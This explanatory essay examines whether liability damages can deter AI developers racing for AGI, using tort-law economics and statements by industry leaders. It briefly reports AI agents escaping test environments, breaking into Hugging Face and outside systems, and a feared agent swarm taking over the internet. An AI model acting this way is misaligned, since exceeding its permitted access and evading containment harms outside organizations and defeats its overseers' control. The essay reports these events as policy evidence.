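# Winner-take-all expectations and the limits of liability in an AI race

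## What is the argument that damages cannot slow an AI race?

Accident liability law determines when a person or company that has caused harm must pay the victim. These payments, called damages, compensate victims and also deter harm, because a company that expects to pay for its accidents has a reason to cause fewer of them. Some legal scholars want to rely on this deterrence to make the developers of advanced AI more careful.

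The argument starts from the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. If the people running the leading companies believe that whoever builds AGI first will permanently dominate everyone else, a lawsuit will seem minor compared with what they could gain. If they also believe that a bad enough accident would leave no working courts, they won't expect to be sued for the worst accidents. According to this argument, the threat of damages will not slow them down in either case.

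The question matters in practice because reformers want liability to increase as AI systems become more autonomous and general. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in which the law professor Gabriel Weil would propose insurance requirements that rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) defends a Rhode Island bill that would make the developer pay when an AI system commits a wrong that neither its user nor any intermediary intended or could have foreseen.

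### How the threat of damages works

The standard account of liability comes from the economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005). Suppose a firm spends x on care, the chance of an accident at that level of spending is p(x), and an accident causes harm h. A firm that has to pay for the harm faces an expected cost of x + p(x)h and chooses the level of care that minimizes it. That level is also best for society, because the firm bears the cost of both care and accidents.

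Suppose a developer can run a $2 million safety test that cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Its expected damages (the probability of harm times the award) fall from $10 million to $5 million. Because the test costs less than the $5 million it saves, even a firm that cares only about money will run it.

That calculation assumes strict liability, under which a firm must pay for harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Under negligence, the more common rule, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. This gives it a stronger incentive to meet the standard, because if a court would count the test as reasonable care, running it reduces the developer's expected damages from $10 million to zero. But a firm that meets the standard pays nothing for the remaining risk, so, as Shavell shows, it will do too much of the risky activity.

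This drawback matters in a race, where much of the danger may lie in what a company builds and how soon. Weil gives the example of an SUV driver who runs over a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to treat AI companies the same way, checking whether they used well-established safety practices but not whether they should have built the system at all.

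*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that negligence law in the United States already covers AI developers. In one of its hypothetical cases, researchers test a model by prompting it to write a computer worm, which escapes through a hole in the company's containment and spreads to millions of machines. Strict liability is less likely to apply, because American courts keep it mainly for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo thinks courts are unlikely to extend it to AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful.

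Compensatory damages cover the victim's loss, and punitive damages go beyond that to punish or deter. Shavell thinks the best general argument for punitive damages is that injurers sometimes escape liability. If courts hold injurers liable for only one harm in four, an award of four times the harm makes the expected payment equal to the harm.

A company cannot pay more in damages than it has. Its shareholders have limited liability, so they lose at most what they invested, and victims cannot pursue the shareholders' houses and savings for the rest. Dari Mattiacci (2003) gives limited assets and legal rules of this kind as reasons an injurer may be judgment-proof, or unable to pay a court award in full.

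### The premises

Weil wants to make liability the centerpiece of AI governance, but concedes in *The limits of liability* (2024) that winner-take-all races may create distortions that liability does not fully address. The argument that damages cannot slow the race builds on this concession and has three premises.

The first premise is that leaders expect the first developer to dominate. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals on this assumption, setting the second-place share (the fraction of the total gain that goes to a developer who is not first) at roughly zero. The premise is about what leaders believe. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, takes industry leaders' public statements to be sincere and adds that whether they are right hardly matters for predicting how they compete. Evidence that leaders expect several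 profitable winners would therefore refute the premise, while evidence that they are mistaken would do so only if it changed their minds. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that they are mistaken. It says that a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals including states, requires somebody to stay in control of the most powerful systems, and that fast, incautious development makes this less likely.

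The next premise is that taking care slows a developer down. Without it, the size of the prize would be irrelevant, because a large prize does not reduce the damages a firm expects to pay. If the developer in the example could run its $2 million test without losing ground to rivals, it would still come out $3 million ahead, however much first place was worth. But testing takes time, and losing time lowers the chance of winning. Suppose the test lowers that chance by one percentage point, and first place is worth $1 trillion more than second. The test then costs the developer $10 billion in expected winnings and still saves it only $5 million in expected damages.

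This premise is false for safety work that takes no time or helps a company win. For example, Trout points out that a firm that stopped its chatbots from making things up would gain a substantial advantage over its competitors. Trout thinks preventing rare catastrophes is different because the risks are so uncertain that reducing them brings no reliable competitive advantage. If that is right, the argument applies to the kind of care that matters most for preventing catastrophe, but is much weaker for everyday product safety.

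With only the first two premises, a legislature could simply raise the award until the test was worthwhile again. That would take about $2 trillion, since half a percent of that is $10 billion. A developer that really expected to pay $2 trillion would run the test despite the trillion-dollar prize. The argument therefore needs a third premise, that damages stop at what victims can collect. If the developer's reachable assets come to $300 billion, the test can save it at most half a percent of that, or $1.5 billion. The negligence rule's stronger incentive would double the saving to $3 billion, still well short of $10 billion. Raising the award from $300 billion to $20 trillion would make no difference to this developer.

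In general, then, care pays when

Δp × min(D, A) > c + Δw × V

where Δp is the cut in the chance of an accident, D the award, A the assets a court can reach, c the direct cost of care, Δw the cut in the chance of winning, and V the amount by which first place beats second. (This is the strict liability version.) Once D exceeds A, a larger award changes nothing. For the argument to succeed, that point has to arrive before the award is big enough to make up for the lost chance of winning.

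The third premise could be false for a particular company and a particular accident, either because the prize is smaller or because the company has more assets when the judgment arrives. If the prize were $100 billion, the same delay would cost $1 billion. An award of about $200 billion would outweigh that, and a developer with $300 billion could pay it. The value of A also depends on what the company owns at the time of the judgment. A company that has just won a trillion-dollar prize has a trillion dollars for its victims to pursue, as long as courts can still reach it. Trout makes a related criticism of the usual model of judgment-proof firms, which includes only the money a firm has now and leaves out the future profits it would lose in a bankruptcy.

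### Four ways a threat of damages can lose its force

The claim that AI companies have nothing to fear from the courts can refer to several different problems, and a remedy for one may not solve another.

A company that can pay damages, and expects to, may still go ahead if winning the race is worth more. Tan considers making developers post money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy an uncertified system, but grants that the loss may be "a rational price to pay for total strategic dominance." Trout suspects that this is much of the problem. His intuition is that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of a major accident. If so, their confidence that no accident will happen would explain it just as well as the size of the prize. Where the prize is the obstacle,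 a larger award that victims could collect would still help, and so would a smaller gap between the rewards for first and second place.

A firm's assets can also limit the damages it pays, with or without a race. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an injurer with $30,000 who treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. Similarly, an electric utility worth a hundred million dollars may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because a hundred million is all it stands to lose. Such a firm still has some reason to avoid an accident that would ruin it, but no reason to care how far the losses exceed its assets. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* applies this to an AI system that kills a million people, where the award would bankrupt the company and any further harm would be irrelevant to its financial interests.

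How many AI companies are in this position depends on the size of the accident. Trout judges that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, but that several startups would probably have gone bankrupt. Those judgments rest on finances from the first half of 2025, and the leading startups have grown enormously since. Any of these companies might not survive an accident costing several trillion dollars.

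Even a company that owns trillions cannot be made to pay damages if the victims are dead or the courts have stopped working. Weil groups this case with the previous one as uninsurable risks, those that might cause harm too large for a compensatory award to be enforceable in practice. But the two cases need different remedies. Forcing a company to hold more capital or buy more insurance raises the amount it can pay in damages, but does nothing if nobody is left to file a claim. Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses, harmful events small enough to compensate that could easily have become catastrophes. He admits that this works only if there is likely to be some warning before the catastrophe. Collection could also fail with everyone alive, if winning the race made the company powerful enough to ignore a court order.

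Finally, Tan argues that in a race, the wish to avoid a disaster that would harm all rivals equally gives a developer no reason to hold back, even if the disaster would destroy the world. This argument concerns the harm the developer itself would suffer, apart from any lawsuit. If a rival deploys first and its system fails, the developer that held back suffers the same disaster as the one that went ahead. However large the harm, it is the same whether the developer leads or follows, so the developer weighs only the prize against the expense of going first. The result depends on the disaster being equally likely whoever leads, and a developer that thinks its rival is more careful than itself would have a reason to let the rival go first.

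Only the company that deploys has to pay damages, so they do not cancel in this way. In Tan's model, damages raise the value that AGI must reach before anyone deploys it. A shared disaster is therefore not an objection to liability itself, but it does make the developers' wish to survive a weaker restraint, and that is what one would otherwise rely on when nobody is left to sue.

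## Do AI leaders expect the first developer to dominate, and is that expectation sound?

How much a developer expects to gain by being first depends on what its leaders believe, and AI leaders have expressed three different beliefs about the race.

Some AI leaders expect the first company to build AGI to keep most of the market for a long time. Some expect it to gain a decisive strategic advantage over governments as well as competitors. And some think that AGI is coming whatever they do, and that it would be better for them to build it than for a less careful rival to do so.

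How well liability can deter a company depends on why the company wants to be first. Market dominance is worth money, which a court can take away, but a company with a decisive strategic advantage might be able to ignore the court. A leader who fears what a rival would do with AGI has a reason to hurry even if coming first would earn nothing, so we can't tell from a revenue forecast how much that leader would give up to win.

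### What leaders have said about coming second

The commercial statements are mostly about spending. On Alphabet's July 2024 earnings call, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that the risk of underinvesting in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting, because Google could find other uses for data centers it had built too early.

In a September 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Heath, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said it was "quite possible" that AI was a bubble. He said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of building too slowly was higher. Briefly's *Mark Zuckerberg says he'd rather risk 'misspending a couple of hundred billion'* quotes him as saying that a company that built too slowly would be "out of position" if superintelligence (AI smarter than humans) came early. Molla's *Zuckerberg* reports that Meta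 was spending $600 billion on American data centers and infrastructure through 2028.

That reasoning holds even if the race is not winner-take-all. Suppose Meta sees a one in five chance that superintelligence comes early. Overbuilding would waste $200 billion if it doesn't, so overbuilding pays if being late would cost Meta more than $800 billion. A company could lose that much by coming second in a market with several profitable winners.

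Zuckerberg did not sound like he was betting the company, either. In Heath's notes on the conversation, published in Sources as *I saw Meta's new AI lab*, Zuckerberg recalls that earlier infrastructure booms put many companies out of business, and that their distressed assets were then a great opportunity for whoever was left to buy them.

The most extreme statement from industry is second-hand. The investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast in 2024 that Google's co-founder Larry Page had often told people inside the company that he would rather go bankrupt than lose this race. If Page said this and meant it, liability could not have deterred him, because the most it can do to a company is bankrupt it. But the remark is weak evidence, since no first-hand record of it has come out and Page had not run Google since 2019.

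The clearest talk of a decisive strategic advantage comes from OpenAI's early years, in emails made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. In 2017 the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company that Musk wanted to run. Two of them, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. In the same email, published in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, they listed avoiding "an AGI dictatorship" among OpenAI's goals. They wrote that Musk feared such a dictatorship under Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and that they feared it too. OpenAI (2024) says it rejected Musk's terms that September.

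These emails are better evidence of belief than a press statement would be, because the founders were writing to one another and had no investors or regulators to impress. But they were also negotiating over who would be in charge, so Sutskever and Brockman had a reason to exaggerate the danger of choosing Musk. Even so, fearing a dictatorship makes little sense unless you think whoever controls AGI could keep everyone else from catching up.

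In a February 2023 text message to Musk that Internal Tech Emails (2026) reprinted, Altman credited OpenAI with ensuring that neither Google nor anyone else was on a path to unilateral control over AGI. He was trying to placate an angry former partner, but if he believed what he wrote, he no longer expected a single winner.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that AI could allow a "surprise seizure of power" by a range of dangerous actors, and gave the example of a fully automated drone army that obeys unlawful orders. In an essay that January, he ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports. Amodei thinks a company like his own could suddenly gain that kind of power, but neither warning is a forecast that the first developer will take over.

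The belief that it is better to build AI oneself than to leave it to a rival is older than OpenAI. In May 2015, seven months before OpenAI's announcement, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it therefore seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email is the first in the compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Amodei makes a similar argument about a different rival in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), writing that not building the technology would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers.

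### What the calls for a slowdown reveal

That essay was mainly a call to slow down, and it followed a year of similar statements. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies would join. "I think so," Hassabis answered, in the account that New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces. He added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be no use unless the rest of the world agreed to at least minimum standards.

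Amodei and Hassabis also appeared together at Davos. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good but would require coordination. Amodei, who thought AI might surpass humans at everything in one to two years, said he would prefer Hassabis's estimate of five to ten. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, pointed out that he could just slow down. Amodei replied that he couldn't, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. He said that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the race would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident that the two of them could work that out.

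In July, 1,171 employees of the companies with the most advanced models signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a deliberate slowdown possible, but did not ask anyone to slow down. They said this effort was needed because each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a signatory at OpenAI, wrote in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally."

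Amodei's essay followed on September 12. He gave two reasons for his change of pace. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, during testing, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Amodei worried that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

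His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevents such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

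The replies came within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk wrote "Dario is right", Altman agreed that frontier development needed to be paced, and Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Grech (2026) reports in *Dario Is Right* that Altman also promised to admit independent evaluators. Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, called the idea worth considering, according to *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that cites the *Financial Times*.

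These people may still believe in a winner-take-all race. Suppose two companies have equal chances of winning, and first place is worth $1 trillion more than second. If one pauses alone and its chance falls from 50 to 40 percent, the pause costs it $100 billion in expected winnings. If both pause for the same time, each still has a 50 percent chance, so the pause doesn't hurt either company's position in the race. A leader who thinks first place is worth $1 trillion more than second can therefore endorse a joint pause as readily as one who thinks the difference is $10 billion.

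Musk, for example, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in frontier development, as Grech recalls, and launched xAI the same year.

The conditions that leaders attach to a slowdown reveal more about their expectations than their endorsement of it does. Berkowitz quotes Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, because otherwise projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead and create a significant national security risk. Amodei still believes that second place would be dangerous, though for countries rather than companies. He also recommends a coordinated slowdown on the grounds that it would not sacrifice commercial advantage or the American lead, which implies that he thinks such leads matter.

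What companies give up on their own is even better evidence, because a company that slows down alone risks falling behind. The September statements gave up little by this measure, since letting evaluators in may expose bad practice but doesn't by itself delay a model. Altman's announcement that OpenAI had too much safety work to do to go public in 2026 seems like a bigger sacrifice, but OpenAI was forgoing money from investors, not necessarily time in the race.

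Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that OpenAI, too, has lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. A company convinced that losing a few weeks meant losing everything might have pressed on regardless. But OpenAI was responding to its own agents' misbehavior, not freely choosing to let others catch up, so the delays are evidence against only the most extreme version of the belief that the first developer will dominate.

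The 2026 statements therefore mostly show that AI leaders want a rule that binds everyone. A leader can want such a rule and still hold strong beliefs about winning, and Amodei's strong belief is part of his argument.

### How far to trust the statements

Leaders also gain from what they say about the race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei is sincere but points out that when he called for pacing, Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that all his proposals would benefit the company. Karpf writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public." Karpf also doubts that evaluators embedded in AI companies would restrain anyone, because they would either earn far less than the engineers beside them and end up applying for jobs at the company, or rely on people with a stake in its success for equal pay.

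David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, the effort was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules written to suit the companies they govern. Berkowitz suggests another motive, which is that accepting limits may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms it did not choose.

Companies that are behind also hold views that suit their position. Meta has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and in August 2026 Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay warning against letting a few companies, institutions or governments control advanced AI. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that he also defended distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The right to do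 this is useful to a company whose rivals have stronger models. Altman's view in 2015 that somebody other than Google should be first was also convenient, since he had no AI company yet.

None of this proves that the leaders are insincere, since people often come to believe what suits them. But it means that their agreement may not count as independent confirmation, and that their talk of a huge prize deserves as much suspicion as their talk of restraint. A company raising money has an incentive to describe the prize as enormous. Karpf mentions that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion.

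Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Amodei gained little by telling readers to worry about AI companies. His January essay also described the trillions of dollars at stake as a "trap", although Quartz thought the essay also read as a positioning statement. The private emails of 2015 and 2017 deserve more weight for the same reason, and they are much stronger evidence of fear of a rival's AGI than of an expectation of lasting profits.

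### The case that the first developer would dominate

Nick Bostrom gave the standard account of a decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that whether the front-runner gains one depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and on how far behind the next project is. If the change takes a week and the runner-up is six months behind, the front-runner will have won before the runner-up begins it. If the change takes decades, several projects will go through it at the same time.

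A long lead is not enough to dominate if the leader can't do much with it. The United States had atomic bombs for four years before the Soviet Union tested one, but that lead did not give it control of the world.

The best reason to expect dominance is that AI is speeding up AI research. Suppose the leader is three months ahead of its rival, and that any company whose AI reaches a certain level can then do research ten times as fast. In the three months before its rival reaches that level, the leader makes progress that would have taken thirty months at the old speed. The rival then speeds up too and stays three months behind, but the gap in ability is now ten times what it was. The leader would have a decisive advantage if thirty months' worth of progress were enough to shut the rival out within three months.

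By late 2026 the first part of this story had some support. Amodei sees self-improvement starting across the industry, including at Anthropic. How far it will go is less clear. At Davos, Minton Beddoes asked whether AI would cross a winner-takes-all threshold by improving itself, or whether followers could still catch up. Hassabis called full self-improvement without humans an unknown. He expected it to work in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but to go more slowly where answers require physical experiments. Amodei expected it to go faster than people imagine, but agreed that making chips and training models take time that AI cannot easily shorten.

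Computing power, or compute, could make a lead grow, and a rival can't copy a data center the way it can copy an idea. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their AI were equally capable. The gain in speed is smaller than the difference in compute because researchers can't usefully run every experiment at once.

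Leads may also be longer than they appear from comparisons of public models, because companies have models they have not released. When OpenAI cancelled a model's release in September 2026, it still had the model. A company that keeps its best model to itself can use it for research while giving rivals no outputs to learn from.

### The case that it would not

So far, leading AI developers have been overtaken. In January 2026 Minton Beddoes recalled that a year earlier DeepMind had seemed to lag OpenAI, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had just astonished everyone. By the Davos meeting, OpenAI had declared a "code red", and Hassabis thought Google was back near the top. By September, Karpf was describing Anthropic as winning the race.

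Anthropic also made money despite entering the market late. It was founded in 2021 by people including Amodei, who had previously worked at OpenAI. Amodei told the Davos audience that its revenue had grown from zero to $100 million in 2023, then to $1 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in 2025. Those sums show that the early leader has so far left a substantial share of the market to a newcomer.

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Brockman announced that the world had entered the AGI era, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed. Legg disagreed, and doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which is AI that can do most economically valuable mental work. If Brockman and Huang are right, the first developer of AGI has not dominated, since OpenAI still has strong competitors, but if Legg is right, the expectation that the first developer will dominate has yet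 to be tested.

People who expect the first developer to dominate can fairly reply that dominance depends on whether AI can improve itself without help, not on whether it qualifies as AGI. Companies overtook one another while humans did most of the research, and that history is weaker evidence about a period when AI does it. But the expectation of dominance then rests on a forecast, and nothing in the commercial record supports it.

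Distillation and theft make a lead harder to keep. A company that sells access to its best model lets rivals collect the outputs and train their own models on them, which Anthropic accused DeepSeek of doing earlier in 2026. Parrack argues that the American lead is effectively an illusion if China can close most of it overnight by distilling American models, stealing them, or copying secret research methods. Parrack also argues that the leading companies are not on track to secure themselves against a determined state. Keeping a model private prevents distillation by customers, but the company gives up the revenue from selling access and is no better protected against spies.

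Some developers also give their models away. Meta released one in August 2026 that runs on a personal computer, and DeepSeek publishes its models for download. Free models can limit the winner's profits even if they are a few months behind the best, because when one is good enough for a customer's purpose, the leader can charge only for the difference. This limit also depends on the speed of progress, since a few months' lead would be worth much more if an AI improved itself very quickly.

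A company that tried to dominate states would also have to overcome their resistance. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal lead in AI models would turn into military domination, when manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics also decide who wins. He also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. A government that saw such an advantage coming would have reasons to act early, for example by stealing the technology or threatening the data centers. The company's own government would also have reasons to intervene. Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September 2026, saying "whoever wins AI wins" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). A president who believes that is unlikely to let a private company keep the gains for itself.

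If a country does gain a lasting advantage, it may come from having more compute rather than from being first. Parrack estimates that America leads China by a few months in research but has about nine times as much compute. If the two countries' models stayed roughly equal, the United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers. It could put less than it is able to into research, use the rest for safety and security, and keep that advantage. Parrack notes that this could fail if, for example, China pooled its compute while American companies couldn't, or the export controls that limit China's supply of chips collapsed. But if he is right, a country with far more compute can slow down without losing its advantage, because finishing first doesn't determine who has the most compute.

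Parrack even doubts that racing is faster. Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and got into outside systems, and the company had to notify more than 100 organizations of misbehavior. If a steadier pace avoids such setbacks, it may add little or no time overall. That would weaken the premise that care slows a developer down, at least for care that prevents such failures.

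### Better us than them?

Whether one company's victory would be better than another's depends more on how careful the winner would be than on the size of its lead. Every founder seems to think his own company would be more careful. OpenAI's founders did not trust Google, Musk left OpenAI and later started a competitor, and Amodei left it to start another. They cannot all have been right that their own company was the safest, and each of these decisions added another competitor.

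Jacob Coxon, a researcher who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because he thought it more cautious, quit the industry in September 2026 and said that "neither company is acting responsibly". Amodei writes that incidents like the one at Hugging Face, though less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Anthropic might still be more careful than the rest, but one researcher's resignation and these incidents are reasons for a leader to be less sure that winning the race is a service to humanity.

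The belief is easier to defend when the rival is an authoritarian state. Amodei's fear of AI-run surveillance and automated armies depends only on democracies being better holders of such power, not on Anthropic being unusually virtuous. But it justifies keeping a lead over China, not winning a race against Google. And a lead would protect no one if careless development let spies steal the model or produced one that nobody could control.

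The belief that one company will achieve lasting commercial dominance has the least support, because several companies have succeeded in the market and leads have rarely lasted long. A developer could still gain a decisive strategic advantage if AI improves itself fast enough, but it would need to be much more than a few months ahead of the next company.

### Why a mistaken belief still matters

A developer acts on the prize it expects, whether or not the prize exists. The developer in the earlier example, with $300 billion that a court can reach, would run its safety test if first place were worth $100 billion more than second, but not if the difference were $1 trillion. If the true difference is $100 billion but the developer believes it is $1 trillion, it will skip a test that was worth running, and that mistake alone will keep the threat of damages from deterring it.

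Correcting developers' overestimate of the prize would make the threat of liability work again, without a larger damages award or a new law. If the prize really were $1 trillion, evidence of its size would not help. Somebody would have to change the race itself, for example by sharing the gains or getting every competitor to slow down together.

The expectation may still be hard to correct. Rivals can't see each other's unreleased models, so each may think the others are further ahead than they are. Outside evaluators working in several companies could help if the companies let them publish the size of the gaps, although they might find that one company is far ahead. A board could ask for a forecast of what second place would earn and compare it with what companies in second place have earned so far. Such evidence could lower an inflated estimate of future profits fairly quickly. It would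 be less likely to persuade someone who fears an AGI dictatorship, because that person can always answer that no one has gained a decisive lead yet.

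## Why does a limited loss beside a very large gain weaken the threat of damages?

A threat of damages can fail to deter a developer because the developer cannot lose more than it owns, or because the prize for winning the race is worth more than the damages. Economists have studied the cap on losses for decades, mostly in industries without a race, so they know much more about its effects than about the effects of a huge prize.

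### The judgment-proof problem

In Shavell's 1986 model of the judgment-proof problem, an injurer with very few assets takes no care under strict liability. An injurer with more assets takes more care, but generally less than would be best for society until it can pay for nearly all the harm.

A negligence rule makes the problem milder. A poor injurer still behaves negligently, but it starts taking proper care before it has enough assets to pay for the whole harm.

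Shavell's analysis assumes that taking care doesn't require spending money, an assumption that MacMinn (2002) examines in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*. It matters because a company that spends cash on safety has less left to pay victims if an accident happens anyway. In an AI race, taking care mainly means losing time, so the assumption fits fairly well.

The cap on losses also affects which projects a company takes on, as in Shavell's example of the utility and its nuclear plant. Suppose a company with $50 billion in assets could earn $5 billion from a system that has a 5 percent chance of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $25 billion, so unless other people gain a lot from the system, society would be better off without it. But the company can lose only $50 billion, so its expected damages are only $2.5 billion, less than it would earn, and it goes ahead.

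Such a company also has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. Shavell calculates that an injurer with $30,000 who bought $100,000 of coverage would spend 70% of the premium on losses that the victims would otherwise bear.

### Why shareholders can gain from a bad gamble

A share in a company resembles an option, which is a right to buy something at a fixed price without an obligation to do so. Shareholders keep whatever the company is worth beyond its debts, but if it owes more than it is worth, limited liability means they don't have to pay the shortfall. This payoff is convex, meaning that losses are capped while gains can keep growing, which makes riskier choices more attractive.

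Suppose a company has $100 billion in assets and owes $80 billion, leaving $20 billion for its shareholders. It can take a gamble with equal chances of leaving it with $150 billion or $30 billion in assets. The average outcome is $90 billion, a loss of $10 billion. But the shareholders end up with either $70 billion or nothing, an average of $35 billion, which is more than the $20 billion they started with. The lenders' average falls from $80 billion to $55 billion.

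The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling described this incentive to shift risk onto lenders in 1976. Lenders can protect themselves by charging more interest or writing limits on risk into the loan. Most people an AI accident might hurt have no contract with the developer, so they can do neither.

The incentive is strongest when a company is already failing. Suppose the same company's assets fall to $60 billion while it still owes $80 billion, so its shareholders stand to get nothing. Suppose it can also stake all its assets on a gamble that has a 10 percent chance of leaving it with $100 billion and otherwise leaves nothing. The gamble would turn $60 billion into an average of $10 billion, but it would give the shareholders a 10 percent chance of $20 billion. Economists call taking such a risk gambling for resurrection.

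### A careful path and a fast path

The same reasoning applies to an AI developer choosing how fast to go. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets can try to build AGI by a careful path or a fast one. The careful path has a 30 percent chance of winning the race and a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion of harm. The fast path has a 40 percent chance of winning and a 5 percent chance of causing the same harm. As before, V is how much more first place is worth than second, here in billions of dollars. For simplicity, assume that liability is strict, that the two paths cost the same, and that harm is equally likely whether or not the developer wins.

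If the developer pays for all the harm, the careful path is worth

0.3V − 0.01 × 500 = 0.3V − 5

and the fast path is worth

0.4V − 0.05 × 500 = 0.4V − 25.

The fast path raises the developer's expected winnings by a tenth of the prize and its expected damages by $20 billion. The developer therefore comes out ahead only if the prize is more than $200 billion.

But a developer with $50 billion can pay at most $50 billion, whether the award is $500 billion or $5 trillion. Its expected damages are therefore 0.01 × $50 billion = $0.5 billion on the careful path and 0.05 × $50 billion = $2.5 billion on the fast one. Going fast adds only $2 billion to expected damages, so it is worthwhile if the prize is more than $20 billion.

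If the courts can also take the prize to pay damages, a winner that causes the harm loses 50 + V (if that is less than 500), while a loser that causes it loses 50. Expected damages are 0.01 × (50 + 0.3V) on the careful path and 0.05 × (50 + 0.4V) on the fast one. Subtracting these from the expected winnings leaves 0.297V − 0.5 for the careful path and 0.38V − 2.5 for the fast one. The fast path is better if 0.083V is more than 2, which means a prize of more than about $24 billion.

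| What the developer can lose | Careful path | Fast path | Fast pays if the prize exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full harm of $500 billion | 0.3V − 5 | 0.4V − 25 | $200 billion |
| Its own $50 billion | 0.3V − 0.5 | 0.4V − 2.5 | $20 billion |
| Its own $50 billion and the prize | 0.297V − 0.5 | 0.38V − 2.5 | about $24 billion |

Letting courts take the prize makes little difference because the developer loses it only if it both wins and causes the harm, which happens 2 percent of the time on the fast path. Even if courts took everything a developer owned after any accident, the fast path would give it a 38 percent chance of winning and keeping the prize, compared with 29.7 percent on the careful path. When the prize is very large, the careful path is the better choice for the developer only if the fast path's risk of catastrophe exceeds about 26 percent.

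The $24 billion figure depends somewhat on the assumption that harm is equally likely whether or not the developer wins. If only a winning system could cause the harm, and the overall chances of harm stayed the same, the fast path would be worth taking only above about $33 billion. A negligence rule that counted the careful path as reasonable care would also help a little, raising the $20 billion figure to $25 billion, because a careful developer would no longer expect to pay damages.

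Whether the cap or the prize weakens the threat of damages depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is below $20 billion, the threat deters the developer from taking the fast path despite the cap. Between $20 billion and $200 billion, the threat fails because of the cap. For example, a $100 billion prize makes the fast path worth an extra $10 billion in expected winnings, which is less than the extra $20 billion of expected harm but more than the extra $2 billion the developer expects to pay.

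A prize above $200 billion outweighs the damages even for a developer that can pay them in full. Only an award of more than 2.5 times the prize could deter that developer, because the fast path adds 10 percentage points to the chance of winning and only 4 to the chance of paying damages. For a $1 trillion prize, the award would have to exceed $2.5 trillion, and the developer would need enough assets to pay it.

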